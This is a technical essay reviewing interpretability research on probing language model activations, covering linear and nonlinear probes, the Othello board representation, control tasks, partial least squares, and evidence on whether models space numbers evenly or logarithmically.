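They took the small differences as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. The data supports only the second, more cautious claim. Two ReLU neurons can reproduce any linear reading exactly, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so an ideally trained MLP could never do worse than a linear probe. On headlines, the MLP scored 0.097 lower than the linear probe. That shortfall must come from imperfect training on limited data, and an experiment with errors of this size can't detect a gap of 0.008.

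In a reply, *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) probed two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, for the positions of cities and got a different result. Nonlinear probes consistently outperformed linear ones, by a wider margin in GPT-Neo. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result. Chen and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens of a prompt, searched over several sizes of nonlinear probe, and scored predictions by distance on the Earth's surface. They chose that score because 180° east and 180° west are the same longitude, but an ordinary squared error treats them as far apart.

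Their change to the score doesn't fully solve the problem of wrapping, since a linear probe still has to output a latitude and a longitude. Suppose a model represented the Earth as a globe, with three directions for a point's three coordinates. A linear probe could read those coordinates perfectly. But latitude is the arcsine of one of them, and longitude is an angle that jumps at the 180° line, so the same representation would show a gap if the targets were latitude and longitude.

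Near-perfect scores are uninformative for another reason. Tehenan and colleagues found that linear probes matched nonlinear ones at recovering spatial relations such as "above" and "left" from a Llama 3.2 model, and both scored near-perfectly. But their data contained only six basic relations. In a space of thousands of dimensions, linear functions can separate six tight clusters in almost any arrangement, so a nonlinear probe could hardly score higher. Their stronger evidence was that opposite relations pointed in roughly opposite directions after dimensionality reduction with PCA.

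A low score may also mean that the probe has the wrong form. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) decoded the whole numbers from 0 to 999 from the vectors that models look up for number tokens before the first layer. Linear probes like the one Zhu and colleagues had used made the encoding look imprecise. A probe built from sines and cosines recovered the numbers almost perfectly in most of the models, but did poorly on OLMo 2 32B. An ordinary MLP might not have learned this sinusoidal structure, because each model provides only one training vector per number.

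### The Othello board

The Othello case, the earlier example of a poorly chosen target, also shows how a linear representation can produce a real gap between linear and nonlinear probes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million random games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on 64 tiles, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. The network's only input was the sequence of moves, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty.

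The linear probes did badly, with a best error rate of 20.4%, compared with 27–29% on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had no simple linear representation of the board. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same network using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The lowest error rates at any layer were as follows.

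| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also tried the new labels and reports a linear accuracy of up to 99.5%.

The gap arises because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is s·p. A linear probe can add s and p but can't multiply them, and neither one alone predicts the colour when the data include both players' turns. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can learn to multiply. It was therefore computing the colour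 from two variables that the network being probed represented linearly.

Here too, the conclusion depends on which positions are sampled. On black's turns, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, so a linear probe for colour would have succeeded if Li and colleagues had used only those positions. They would then have concluded that the network represents colour linearly, which would not have held on white's turns.

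Changing the labels after a failure could also rescue any hypothesis, so the new labels need support beyond a better score. Nanda and colleagues tested them by altering the state of one tile in the network's activations and counting the errors in its predictions of legal moves for the altered board. With no intervention, there were 2.72 errors on average. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activation step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matches the new board, reduced this to 0.12. Adding the "mine" or "yours" vector reduced it to 0.10. The network therefore uses its representation of the board to predict moves, and adding a vector controls that representation as well as the step-by-step method does.

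### Whether the probe computes the answer

A probe that can multiply can do part of the network's computation itself, and a strong enough probe might do all of it. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had a 26% error rate on a randomly initialized network, so it could not accurately reconstruct the board from any traces of the moves in untrained activations. This shows that training the network mattered, but not how much of the final step in computing the board the probe did.

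Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a more general test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A *control task* keeps the inputs but gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same in every sentence. The network never learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than MLPs of similar accuracy. For release years, an equivalent control might give each artist a random year.

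Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning to predict whether transplanting them will produce the right answer. Transplants from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat the shuffled control.

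*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model purely memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This gap made the method the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that representations can't help a probe learn random labels, because any representation that identifies a word makes that word's fixed label easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the code needed to transmit the labels, which penalises complex probes without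 a separate control task.

None of these measures tests for curvature. The probe fitted on log(x) for x between 100 and 200 would fail completely on random labels, so it would have high selectivity, but it would still predict 429 when x is 1,000.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, look for a principle that determines which probes are admissible. They start from two models that give identical scores to every possible output, each computing the scores in its last layer as a linear function of its final activation. They prove that if the activations and the output weights span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. If the last layer also adds constants, the map may include a shift, which makes it *affine*. Since no behaviour could reveal which coordinates a model uses, they argue that a family of probes should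 not depend on the coordinates, so a family that contains a probe f should also contain f composed with any invertible affine map.

They also require the probes to be simple, in the sense that they form a linear space of finite dimension. The only families that then qualify are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-1 case, and degree 2 adds products of two coordinates, which are needed to read the colour of an Othello disc. A full degree-2 probe on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients, so Lee and Kondor use a compact version that multiplies a few linear readings together. On a task about agreement between tokens, a single such product raised AUROC, a standard measure of classification, by 17 to 20 percentage points over linear probes.

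The criterion is a good reason to try degree 2 after degree 1, but a weaker argument against MLPs than it may appear. A network of 256 neurons also remains a network of 256 neurons after an affine change of coordinates. The criterion excludes such networks because it requires a linear space, and the sum of two of them may need 512 neurons. Ridge regression itself depends on the coordinates, because rescaling one of them changes which weights count as large under the penalty, and therefore changes the fitted probe. The proof applies to the final layer, but Gurnee and Tegmark made their comparison at 60% of the depth. Several nonlinear layers separate that point from the output, and the proof does not rule out two models with identical outputs differing there by a nonlinear map.

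Even at the final layer, the criterion can't distinguish curvature in the network's representation from curvature introduced by the probe. A degree-2 probe on the straight representation log(x)·v can square the logarithm. A linear probe on the curved representation log(x)·v + log(x)²·u makes exactly the same predictions when both probes are fitted on values of x between 100 and 200. For example, both predict 697 when x is 1,000.

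## Partial least squares and the search for directions that track a quantity

A ridge probe assigns a weight to every coordinate of the activation, and these thousands of weights reveal little about how many directions carry the quantity. Partial least squares (PLS) is also a linear regression, but it predicts from a few directions found one after another. Researchers can plot these directions or shift activations along them. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used PLS to look for directions that track birth years, populations and other quantities. Its weakness here is that it searches for directions that follow whatever scale the analyst chose for the target.

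### The algorithm for one target

Let X be a matrix with one row of activations per input, and let y hold the corresponding values of the quantity, both with their averages subtracted. Starting from X₁ = X and y₁ = y, PLS repeats four steps for each component k:

1. Weights: w_k is the vector X_kᵀy_k, rescaled to length one.
2. Scores: t_k = X_k w_k, the position of each input along that direction.
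3. Loadings: p_k = X_kᵀt_k/(t_kᵀt_k) and c_k = y_kᵀt_k/(t_kᵀt_k), the slopes from regressing the activations and the target on the scores.
4. Deflation: X_{k+1} = X_k − t_k p_kᵀ and y_{k+1} = y_k − c_k t_k, which removes whatever the scores account for.

The prediction is c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + …, plus the average of the target. Each score is a linear function of the original activation, so the prediction is too. A PLS model is therefore a linear probe and has the same limitations. *Cross decomposition*, a guide to scikit-learn, the software library that Heinzerling and Inui used, describes PLS as a regularised linear regression in which the number of components controls the strength of the regularisation. When the number of components equals the number of independent directions in X, PLS gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares.

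PLS chooses the unit-length direction whose scores have the greatest covariance with the target, so the first weight vector is proportional to Xᵀy. The square of that covariance is the product of the variance of the scores, the variance of the target, and the squared correlation between the scores and the target. PLS therefore favours directions in which the activations vary a lot and also correlate with the target, whereas PCA maximises only the variance of the scores.

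This example uses two activation coordinates, a and b, for each of four works. Coordinate b is 2 for a film and −2 for a song, and a is b plus the work's year, measured in decades from 1960.

| Work | a | b | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song, 1950 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Film, 1950 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Song, 1970 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Film, 1970 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first PCA direction is roughly (0.75, 0.66). It mostly separates films from songs, and regressing the year on it gives an R² of 0.07. For PLS, Xᵀy is (4, 0), so the first weight vector is (1, 0), the scores are the values of a, and R² is 0.20. The loadings are p₁ = (1, 0.8) and c₁ = 0.2. Deflation reduces the first coordinate to zero and leaves 0.4, 1.2, −1.2 and −0.4 in the second. The target's residuals are the negatives of these values, −0.4, −1.2, 1.2 and 0.4, so adding the second component makes the prediction exact. In the original coordinates,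 the prediction is a − b.

A regression on both PCA directions would also be perfect here, but PLS usually needs fewer components. scikit-learn's *Principal Component Regression vs Partial Least Squares Regression* gives an example with 500 random points and a target that depends on the direction with the least variance. With one component, R² on test points is −0.026 for PCA and 0.658 for PLS. With two components, PCA reaches 0.673.

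### How the scale of the target shapes the result

If a representation is purely logarithmic, h(x) = log(x)·v, PLS finds the direction v whether the target is x or log(x), because the activations vary only along v. R² is 1 for log(x) but lower for x, and further components can't raise it because deflation removes all the variation in the activations after the first component. An analyst who tried both targets would therefore see that the representation is logarithmic.

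PLS results are harder to interpret when the activations encode more than one function of x. Suppose that one direction carries log(x) and another, at right angles to it, carries x itself, scaled so that the two have equal variance. If the target is x, PLS gives more weight to the second direction and reaches an R² of 0.95 with one component and 1 with two. If the target is log(x), it gives more weight to the first direction and reaches the same R² values. With two components, a plot of predicted against true values would be a straight line in both analyses. An analyst who ran only one of them could therefore report either a linear or a logarithmic number line from the same activations, depending on the target chosen.

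Both analysts would be right about linear readability, because a linear probe can read both x and log(x). But it would be a mistake to infer from evenly spaced predictions that the activations are evenly spaced. In this example, the activations change much faster at low x than at high x. Critics have since argued that PLS missed a logarithmic encoding of numbers in real language models.

The scale of the target also determines which inputs matter most. The vector Xᵀy is a sum of activations, each multiplied by the difference between its target and the average target. Influence is spread fairly widely when the targets are birth years, but when they are populations, a handful of countries and huge cities can dominate both the first direction and the squared errors in R² unless the analyst takes logarithms first.

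### What a component count can show

A curved manifold tends to need more components than a straight one, because later components have to correct the uneven spacing along the first. For the parabola (x, x²), with x spread evenly from 0 to 10, the first weight vector is proportional to (1, 10), because x² varies far more than x. One component predicts x with an R² of 0.94, and adding the second makes the prediction exact.

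But the songs and films also needed two components, even though their manifold was straight and evenly spaced. The average activation for each year is (year, 0), since the contributions of the medium cancel. The first component contains the medium as well as the year, and the second subtracts the medium. Real activations contain many such contributions, so PLS may need several components even when the representation is perfectly straight.

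A low component count doesn't show that a manifold is straight either. For example, a half circle turns through 180 degrees but yields only one component when the activations are (cos θ, sin θ) and the target is the angle θ, spread evenly from −90° to 90°. The cosine is uncorrelated with the angle over this range, so the first component is the sine alone, which predicts the angle with an R² of 0.986. There is no second component because the residual activations have no covariance with the residual target.

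The number of components PLS needs depends on the units of the coordinates. Suppose the target is the sum of two uncorrelated coordinates with different variances. PLS then needs two components, but only one if the analyst first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The scikit-learn version has this scaling built in.

### Tests for curvature in chemistry

Chemists, who use PLS more than almost anyone, have worked for decades on how to detect nonlinearity. Their typical task is *calibration*, which means predicting the concentration of a substance from the light a sample absorbs at many wavelengths. Under the Beer–Lambert law, absorbance is proportional to concentration, but the magazine *Spectroscopy* lists several causes of deviation, including saturation at high concentration. A calibration based on dilute samples can therefore look linear but fail on concentrated ones.

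*Detection of nonlinearity in multivariate calibration* (1998) compared graphical and numerical tests on three simulated datasets, where the right answer was known, and on four sets of near-infrared measurements. It recommended Mallows's augmented partial residual plot as the most widely applicable. To make this plot for a PLS model, the analyst adds the square of a component's scores to the regression, then plots the sum of the linear term, the squared term and the residuals against the scores. A nonlinear relation shows up as a curve.

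The same paper used the *runs test*, which counts unbroken stretches of positive or negative residuals, to judge whether a bend could be due to chance. Residuals that scatter randomly around a line change sign often, while those from a straight line fitted to a logarithmic curve form an arch with only three long runs. A column in Spectroscopy (2005) discusses the Durbin–Watson statistic for the same purpose. This statistic is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring residuals divided by the sum of squared residuals. It is about 2 if neighbours are unrelated and lower if they resemble each other.

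The amount of data these tests need depends on the curve and on where the samples lie. In simulations of curved calibration lines, *Evaluation of nonlinearity testing procedures on simulated data* found that detecting curvature required at least 25 measurements for an acceptable prediction error. Detecting a logarithm of the calendar year within one century takes far more measurements, because the logarithm is almost straight over that range.

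Chemists mainly want accurate predictions, so it doesn't matter to them if extra PLS components absorb the curvature. Someone studying activations wants to detect that curvature, and a test on the residuals of the full model would miss it because the extra components have already fitted it. It makes more sense to test the scores of the first component, although in the half circle even these depart from a line only slightly. Nonlinear versions of PLS model the curvature explicitly. *Nonlinear Partial Least Squares* (Hassel, 2003) studies a form that places a nonlinear function of one variable between the projections. If the activations are log(x)·v and the target is x, one component followed by an exponential would be exact.

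### Birth years, populations and places

Heinzerling and Inui studied six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each, they sampled 1,000 popular entities from Wikidata and asked a language model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the activation at the last token of the name, 30% of the way through the network. They used the model's numerical answer as the target, so R² measures how well the activation predicts that answer, whether or not it is correct.

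The table below gives the results for Llama 2 13B, whose activations have 5,120 coordinates. The last three columns give the number of components at the best R² and the numbers needed to reach 95% and 80% of that R².

| Property | Best R² | Components at best | For 95% | For 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
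| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Two or three components were also enough to reach 80% of the best R² on every property in Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. Controls with shuffled answers or random vectors found no predictive directions. Heinzerling and Inui contrast their 2 to 17 components with the 50 to 100 PCA directions that Gurnee and Tegmark used, and conclude that numeric properties are represented more simply than the earlier work suggested. The comparison lowers the upper limit on the number of directions needed. But PCA ranks directions by variance, so a property that accounts for little of the variance will appear in late components even if its representation is simple.

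They are also careful about calling these subspaces small, because estimates for other language models put the number of dimensions in which activations really vary at about 10 to 70. If Llama 2 7B were at the low end, a ten-dimensional subspace for latitude would be most of that space.

Spacing is harder to judge from these scores. The ten birth years in the paper's printed sample run from 1590 to 1957, with seven in the twentieth century. A straight line fits the logarithms of those years with an R² of 0.999, so the scores could hardly distinguish a logarithmic encoding of the calendar year from a linear one. The ten sample populations run from 8,914 to 8,000,000, and for them the same R² is only 0.67, which makes population a much better test. However, the paper mentions no logarithmic transformation of the targets. If the regression used raw populations, the largest places had an outsized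 influence on the fit. In the printed sample, one entry accounts for 73% of the variance. An R² of 0.79 would then mostly reflect how well PLS identifies the largest places, and without a second fit to the logarithm it isn't evidence for either linear or logarithmic spacing.

### Monotonic as against linear

Heinzerling and Inui avoid claiming even spacing by defining a weaker property. They call a numeric property *linearly represented* if the difference between the activations of any two entities with different values is a positive multiple of a steering vector u. This definition is only meaningful if u is the same for all pairs and the activation for the smaller value is always subtracted from the activation for the larger. A numeric property is *monotonically represented* if, in addition, larger values lie further along u. For three entities with values q_h > q_i > q_j, j's activation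 must be further from h's than from i's.

This definition matches straightness, except that it allows positions along the line to jump. It therefore includes the representation log(x)·v and excludes the parabola. Taken literally, it would also exclude activations for real people, because the activation for Popper differs from the activation for anyone else in far more than birth year. The definition can apply only to the part of the activation that concerns the property, and even for that part, the need for several components doesn't settle whether the representation is straight.

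In the test that Heinzerling and Inui derive from the definition, they push activations along u by different amounts and check whether the model's answers rise in the same order. A positive result would be evidence about how the later layers respond, not about where natural activations lie. It would also show only that the response is monotonic, which is a much weaker claim than that it is proportional.

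### Pushing activations along a PLS direction

The experiment was a form of *activation patching*, which means replacing or editing an activation while the network runs and measuring the change in its output. For each direction, Heinzerling and Inui added multiples of the PLS vector in 80 steps, from the minimum to the maximum of what they call the PLS loadings in the training data, to cover the full range of positions along the direction. They edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name, a setting they had found by searching for the strongest effect on birth years. Because the patch shifts an activation from its existing position, an entity near one end of the range can end up well outside it.

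Heinzerling and Inui measured the effect on 100 new entities per property, using the Spearman rank correlation between the size of the push and the model's answer. In Llama 2 13B, the mean correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude, which wraps around at 180°. They take the lower values as a sign that the model encodes those properties less well. Elevation doesn't fit this reading easily, because it had by far the worst R² but one of the strongest responses. PLS can evidently predict a property poorly and still find a direction that strongly affects the model's answer.

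The response can also be very uneven even when the Spearman correlation is high. The unedited model correctly gave Popper's birth year as 1902. Pushing along the first component in the positive direction changed the answer to 1929, then 1932, and finally 1941. In the negative direction, the answer fell to the 1880s, dropped to 1619, stayed there for several steps, then rose to 1888 before ending at 1815. The correlation for this sequence was 0.91. The fifth component had a higher correlation, 0.98, so PLS's first-ranked direction doesn't necessarily control the output most smoothly.

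Population shows the unevenness most clearly. The unedited model gave the population of the German town of Zittau as 40,000. A push of one tenth of the maximum, the first positive step that the paper tabulates, raised the answer to 10 million. At two tenths it was 1.3 billion, and it stayed there until five tenths, when it jumped to 7.5 billion and remained for the rest of the range. Pushing the full distance in the negative direction lowered the answer only to 12,000. The Spearman correlation was 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that activation space, "while apparently monotonic, is not linear in this direction".

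A logarithmic encoding followed by an exponential wouldn't explain these answers either, because each equal push would then multiply the population by the same factor, and the successive factors for Zittau were about 250, 130 and 1. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the jumps may come from how the model splits numbers into tokens and from figures that are frequent in its training data, such as the populations of China and the world. If so, the unevenness could arise in the later layers, and the activations might still be evenly spaced.

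The summary plots average the answers for 100 entities, which can hide sudden jumps in individual answers. If the answer for each entity jumps once, but at a different size of push, the average still rises gradually. Checking whether the response is smooth therefore requires looking at the individual sequences.

The directions also affected properties other than the ones they were named for. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed the model's answers about death years, with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly reasonable, because someone born later usually dies later. But in Llama 2 7B the average effect was 0.65 on the intended property and 0.53 on other properties. In Llama 2 13B the figures were 0.85 and 0.58, though a mean of 0.85 with a stated spread of only 0.07 is hard to reconcile with the individual values for population and longitude. Heinzerling and Inui hypothesize that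 the smaller model has a shared subspace for small and large, which it converts into years or metres according to context. If so, PLS may find much the same direction for any quantity, and we would learn little about how the model spaces birth years in particular by pushing along it.

### Comparisons and the order of items

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked whether models use such directions to compare two entities as well as to recall one fact. They took 5,000 entities from Wikidata, removed those for which Llama 3 8B couldn't give the correct birth year, death year or latitude, and wrote 5,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" With the best of ten prompts, the model correctly answered about 75% of the questions on births and deaths, but only 56% of those on latitude.

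A PLS model with five components predicted birth year, death year and latitude from the activation at the last token of the entity's name, with an R² above 0.8 for each. The researchers then added a multiple of the first component to the activation of the second entity and counted how many answers flipped. For birth and death years, this flipped clearly more answers than adding a vector in a random direction. The gap was narrower for latitude, as one might expect, because the model's accuracy there was close to chance. The effect appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, tested only on birth years, gave broadly similar results.

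These results support the claim that the models use the PLS direction in comparisons, but the experiment has limitations. The measure counts any changed answer, even if the push should have caused the opposite change. A random direction is also a weak control, because activations hardly vary along most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. A PLS direction for an unrelated property would be a stronger control. El-Shangiti and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't explore how sensitive the results are to the size of the push.

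A count of flipped answers fits both an evenly spaced encoding and a logarithmic one, because whether one year is earlier than another depends only on their order, which is the same for the years and for their logarithms. The smallest push that flips an answer could have revealed the spacing. If the comparison depends on positions along one direction, moving someone from 1000 past 1100 should take the same push as moving someone from 1900 past 2000 under an evenly spaced encoding, and nearly twice the push under a logarithmic one.

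Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, kept the directed editing but replaced PLS with PCA. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes and found that the first PCA direction in a middle layer followed the order of the boxes. When they moved the activation of the first box along this direction in equal steps, the model tended to name the object in the second box, then the third, and so on. The model's preference for each object peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched the object's place in the list.

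PCA doesn't use the target, so it can't fit a direction to the analyst's scale. This makes the result better evidence about spacing than a PLS fit would be, at least for seven positions. If the model spaced them like the logarithms of 1 to 7, the gap between the first two would be more than four times the gap between the last two, and equal steps would skip positions near the end of the list. Even so, the answers changed unevenly. In one example, the second and third steps both gave the third object, and the fourth step gave the fifth. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list occupies an interval along the direction, so a step may stay inside one interval or pass over the next. The outputs can therefore change unevenly even when the positions are close to evenly spaced.

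## Are numbers spaced evenly or logarithmically inside language models?

Written numbers are the easiest quantity to test for spacing, because a researcher can choose them freely and spread them over many orders of magnitude. Three studies that did so appear to disagree. One has "linearly" in its title, while the other two report roughly logarithmic spacing. Differences in what each study fitted explain most of the disagreement, but the results don't fully support logarithmic spacing.

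### A linear probe for a logarithm

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave 9,000 addition problems to two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, with 1,000 problems for each number length from 2 to 10 digits. They fitted a ridge probe at every layer to the activation at the last digit of each number, and they report a high R² from the first layer onwards.

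Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict log₂(x) in every experiment, explaining that the raw values vary so widely that regressing on them could give erroneous results. The word "linearly" in their title therefore means that a linear function of the activation recovers the *logarithm* of the number. This is possible if the representation is a straight logarithmic one, log(x)·v. If it were evenly spaced, x·v, a linear probe for log₂(x) would reach an R² of only about 0.30, assuming the numbers are uniform within each length. Taken at face value, the study is evidence against even spacing. A small neural network predicted log₂(x) no better than the linear probe did, which also fits this reading.

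Zhu and colleagues write that they probed log₂(x) throughout, and they did not compare linear targets with logarithmic ones. Cacioli, however, describes their study as finding that linear targets predicted probe accuracy better. The contradiction Cacioli set out to resolve, between a linear finding and a logarithmic one, therefore did not exist in that form.

However, the high R² is weaker evidence for a logarithm than it looks. Even if the activation contained only the number of digits, a probe could reach an R² of 0.990 on these numbers by predicting the average log₂(x) for each length, because log₂(x) varies much more between lengths than within them. The probe at the first layer of Llama 2 7B came close to doing this, giving nearly the same prediction for numbers of the same length. By layer 10 the predictions followed the true values closely. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to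 predict a random third number that had the same length as the two in the problem but didn't appear in it. Those probes did consistently worse, so the activations do contain more than the length.

At every layer, fewer than half of the linear probe's predictions came within 1% of the true number. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models may encode numbers imprecisely, or may use a nonlinear encoding that a linear probe can't fully decode.

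*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* also probes for log₂(x) and shows that the score depends heavily on the text around the number. The probe's R² exceeds 0.998 on a synthetic dataset that mixes decimals with scientific notation, but is 0.51 on numbers taken from scientific papers. The paper attributes the higher score to overfitting to very specific prompt formats.

### An index of spacing

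AlQuabeh and colleagues tried to measure spacing directly. They sampled numbers within about 20 of 10, 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten, and put each one at the end of a prompt that repeated a few other numbers, in the pattern "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=". They recorded the activation at the last equals sign, kept only the cases where the model then repeated x correctly, and projected the activations onto one direction. They then averaged the positions in each group to get one point per power of ten.

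Their *scaling rate index*, β, describes how the gaps between these points grow. If gapᵢ is the distance from the group at 10ⁱ to the next one, they choose α and β to make

gapᵢ ≈ α·βⁱ

as accurate as possible. For a logarithmic representation, every gap is the same and β is 1. For an evenly spaced one, each gap is ten times the last and β is 10. In between, a position proportional to xᵖ gives β = 10ᵖ, so a β of 2 corresponds to x to the power 0.3. If β is below 1, the gaps shrink, and the positions approach a limit that no number, however large, would pass.

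They found the direction with PCA and separately with PLS, using the raw numbers as the target for PLS. To control for the number of tokens, they repeated both analyses with random letter strings of the same lengths as the numbers. For PLS, they treated each string as a number in base 26. The table gives β at the layer where each method explained the most variance.

| Model | PCA, numbers | PCA, letters | PLS, numbers | PLS, letters |
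|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 1.21 | 2.62 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 4.65 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 0.60 | 14.87 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.16 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.33 | 0.47 | 1.93 | 0.97 |

With PCA, every value for numbers is far closer to 1 than to 10. All six are higher with PLS, and Mistral's is above 10, though a standard deviation of 8.28 makes that value nearly meaningless. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that the models compress large numbers and that PLS hides the compression because it fits a direction to its target. This is plausible because the largest numbers dominate the covariance, as they do with raw populations, which stretches the last gap.

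The model might represent only how many digits a number has, which would be a simpler explanation of the PCA result than a number line. Each group straddles a power of ten, so about half its members have one more digit than the other half, and the average number of digits rises by almost exactly one from each group to the next. A model that represented only digit count would therefore get a β of about 1.

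The letter strings were meant to address this, but they only partly do. The first PCA direction explained 31–60% of the variance for numbers and 16–24% for letters. In five of the six models, positions along it also followed the order of the numbers better than that of the letter strings. This supports the claim that numbers lie along a line of their own, but not the claim about spacing, because the letters were compressed as well. In Pythia, β was 0.54 for numbers and 0.53 for letters, and both were well ordered (rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.89), so whatever compresses the letter strings could also compress the numbers.

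Some of the other values mean little because the points weren't in order. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has a β of 1.14 for numbers at a layer where the rank correlation was only 0.41. β also describes positions along a single direction, so bending can look like compression. Where a manifold turns away from that direction, the gaps measured along the direction shrink even if the points are evenly spaced along the curve.

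### Whether narrow ranges hid the curve

AlQuabeh and colleagues suspect that earlier work missed the compression because it used short ranges. They say that the PLS regressions and activation patching in two earlier studies, one by Heinzerling and Inui and the other by El-Shangiti and colleagues, analyse small variations in the activations.

Heinzerling and Inui's edits covered the full range of positions along each direction, so they were not small. The objection is stronger if it concerns the range of the quantities, at least for birth years, whose narrow spread could make a logarithmic relationship look linear. Populations varied enough to reveal such a relationship, and Heinzerling and Inui themselves concluded that the direction for population was not linear.

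AlQuabeh and colleagues' own experiment doesn't test this criticism either. They applied PCA and PLS to the same groups of numbers over the same range, so the range can't explain why the two methods gave different results. Testing the criticism would require applying one method to a single model over a short range and then over a long one.

β is hard to interpret in their experiment on birth years and populations. They calculated it by fitting PLS to the models' answers and dividing the data into four groups. For birth years in Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.50, which they interpret as strong compression. But the benchmarks of 1 and 10 apply only if the inputs are powers of ten. If the four groups are evenly spaced in time, an evenly spaced representation gives a β of 1. A logarithm of the calendar year gives about 0.99 for the twentieth century or 0.84 for the years 1000 to 2000, so neither kind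 of spacing gives a value near 0.50.

A β of 0.50 could also come from how the celebrities were grouped. AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the four groups as equally sized. If this means that each contains the same number of people, the groups' average birth years will be closer together in recent decades, when most of the celebrities were born. For example, average birth years of 1880, 1940, 1970 and 1985 have gaps of 60, 30 and 15 years, so β would be exactly 0.50 even if the model spaced years evenly.

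### Distances between 26 numbers

Cacioli avoided choosing a direction by using *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which compares the distances between activations with those that a hypothesis predicts. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five short sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distance between every pair of averages. The distance between two numbers grows with their difference if they are evenly spaced on a line, and with the difference between their logarithms if they are logarithmically spaced.

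Logarithmic spacing fit the distances clearly better than even spacing. At the layers of Llama 3 8B where the fit was best, logarithmic differences explained 83–88% of the variance in the distances, while plain differences explained 14–32%. Logarithmic differences also fit better at all 16 layers in the second half of Llama and of Mistral 7B. The same was true of Qwen 2.5 7B, but the fit was looser, with an R² of at most 0.54 at every layer except the last.

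If the distances between the same 26 numbers exactly followed either the logarithm or plain differences, the other measure would still have an R² of 0.35. Llama's results are therefore about what a logarithmic representation with some noise would produce, and they rule out even spacing along a straight line.

Even spacing along a curve is a more serious alternative, because the distance between two numbers can then level off as their difference grows. Suppose that each number activates a band of 100 features, and that the next number's band is shifted along by one. Every step from one number to the next is then the same size, but the cosine distance that Cacioli used stops growing once two numbers differ by 100, because their bands no longer overlap. On these 26 numbers, such spacing could not be mistaken for logarithmic spacing. The logarithm would have an R² of about 0.40, whether the distances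 level off at a difference of 100 or of 300.

Other alternatives do better. If the distances reflected only the difference in the number of digits, the logarithm would have an R² of 0.64. If a model grouped numbers by length and spaced them evenly from smallest to largest within each group, the logarithm would have an R² of 0.96. Reading the number of digits and the leading digit gives roughly this arrangement. Cacioli's comparison did not include such piecewise-linear representations, as the paper acknowledges, and its results can't distinguish them from a true logarithm.

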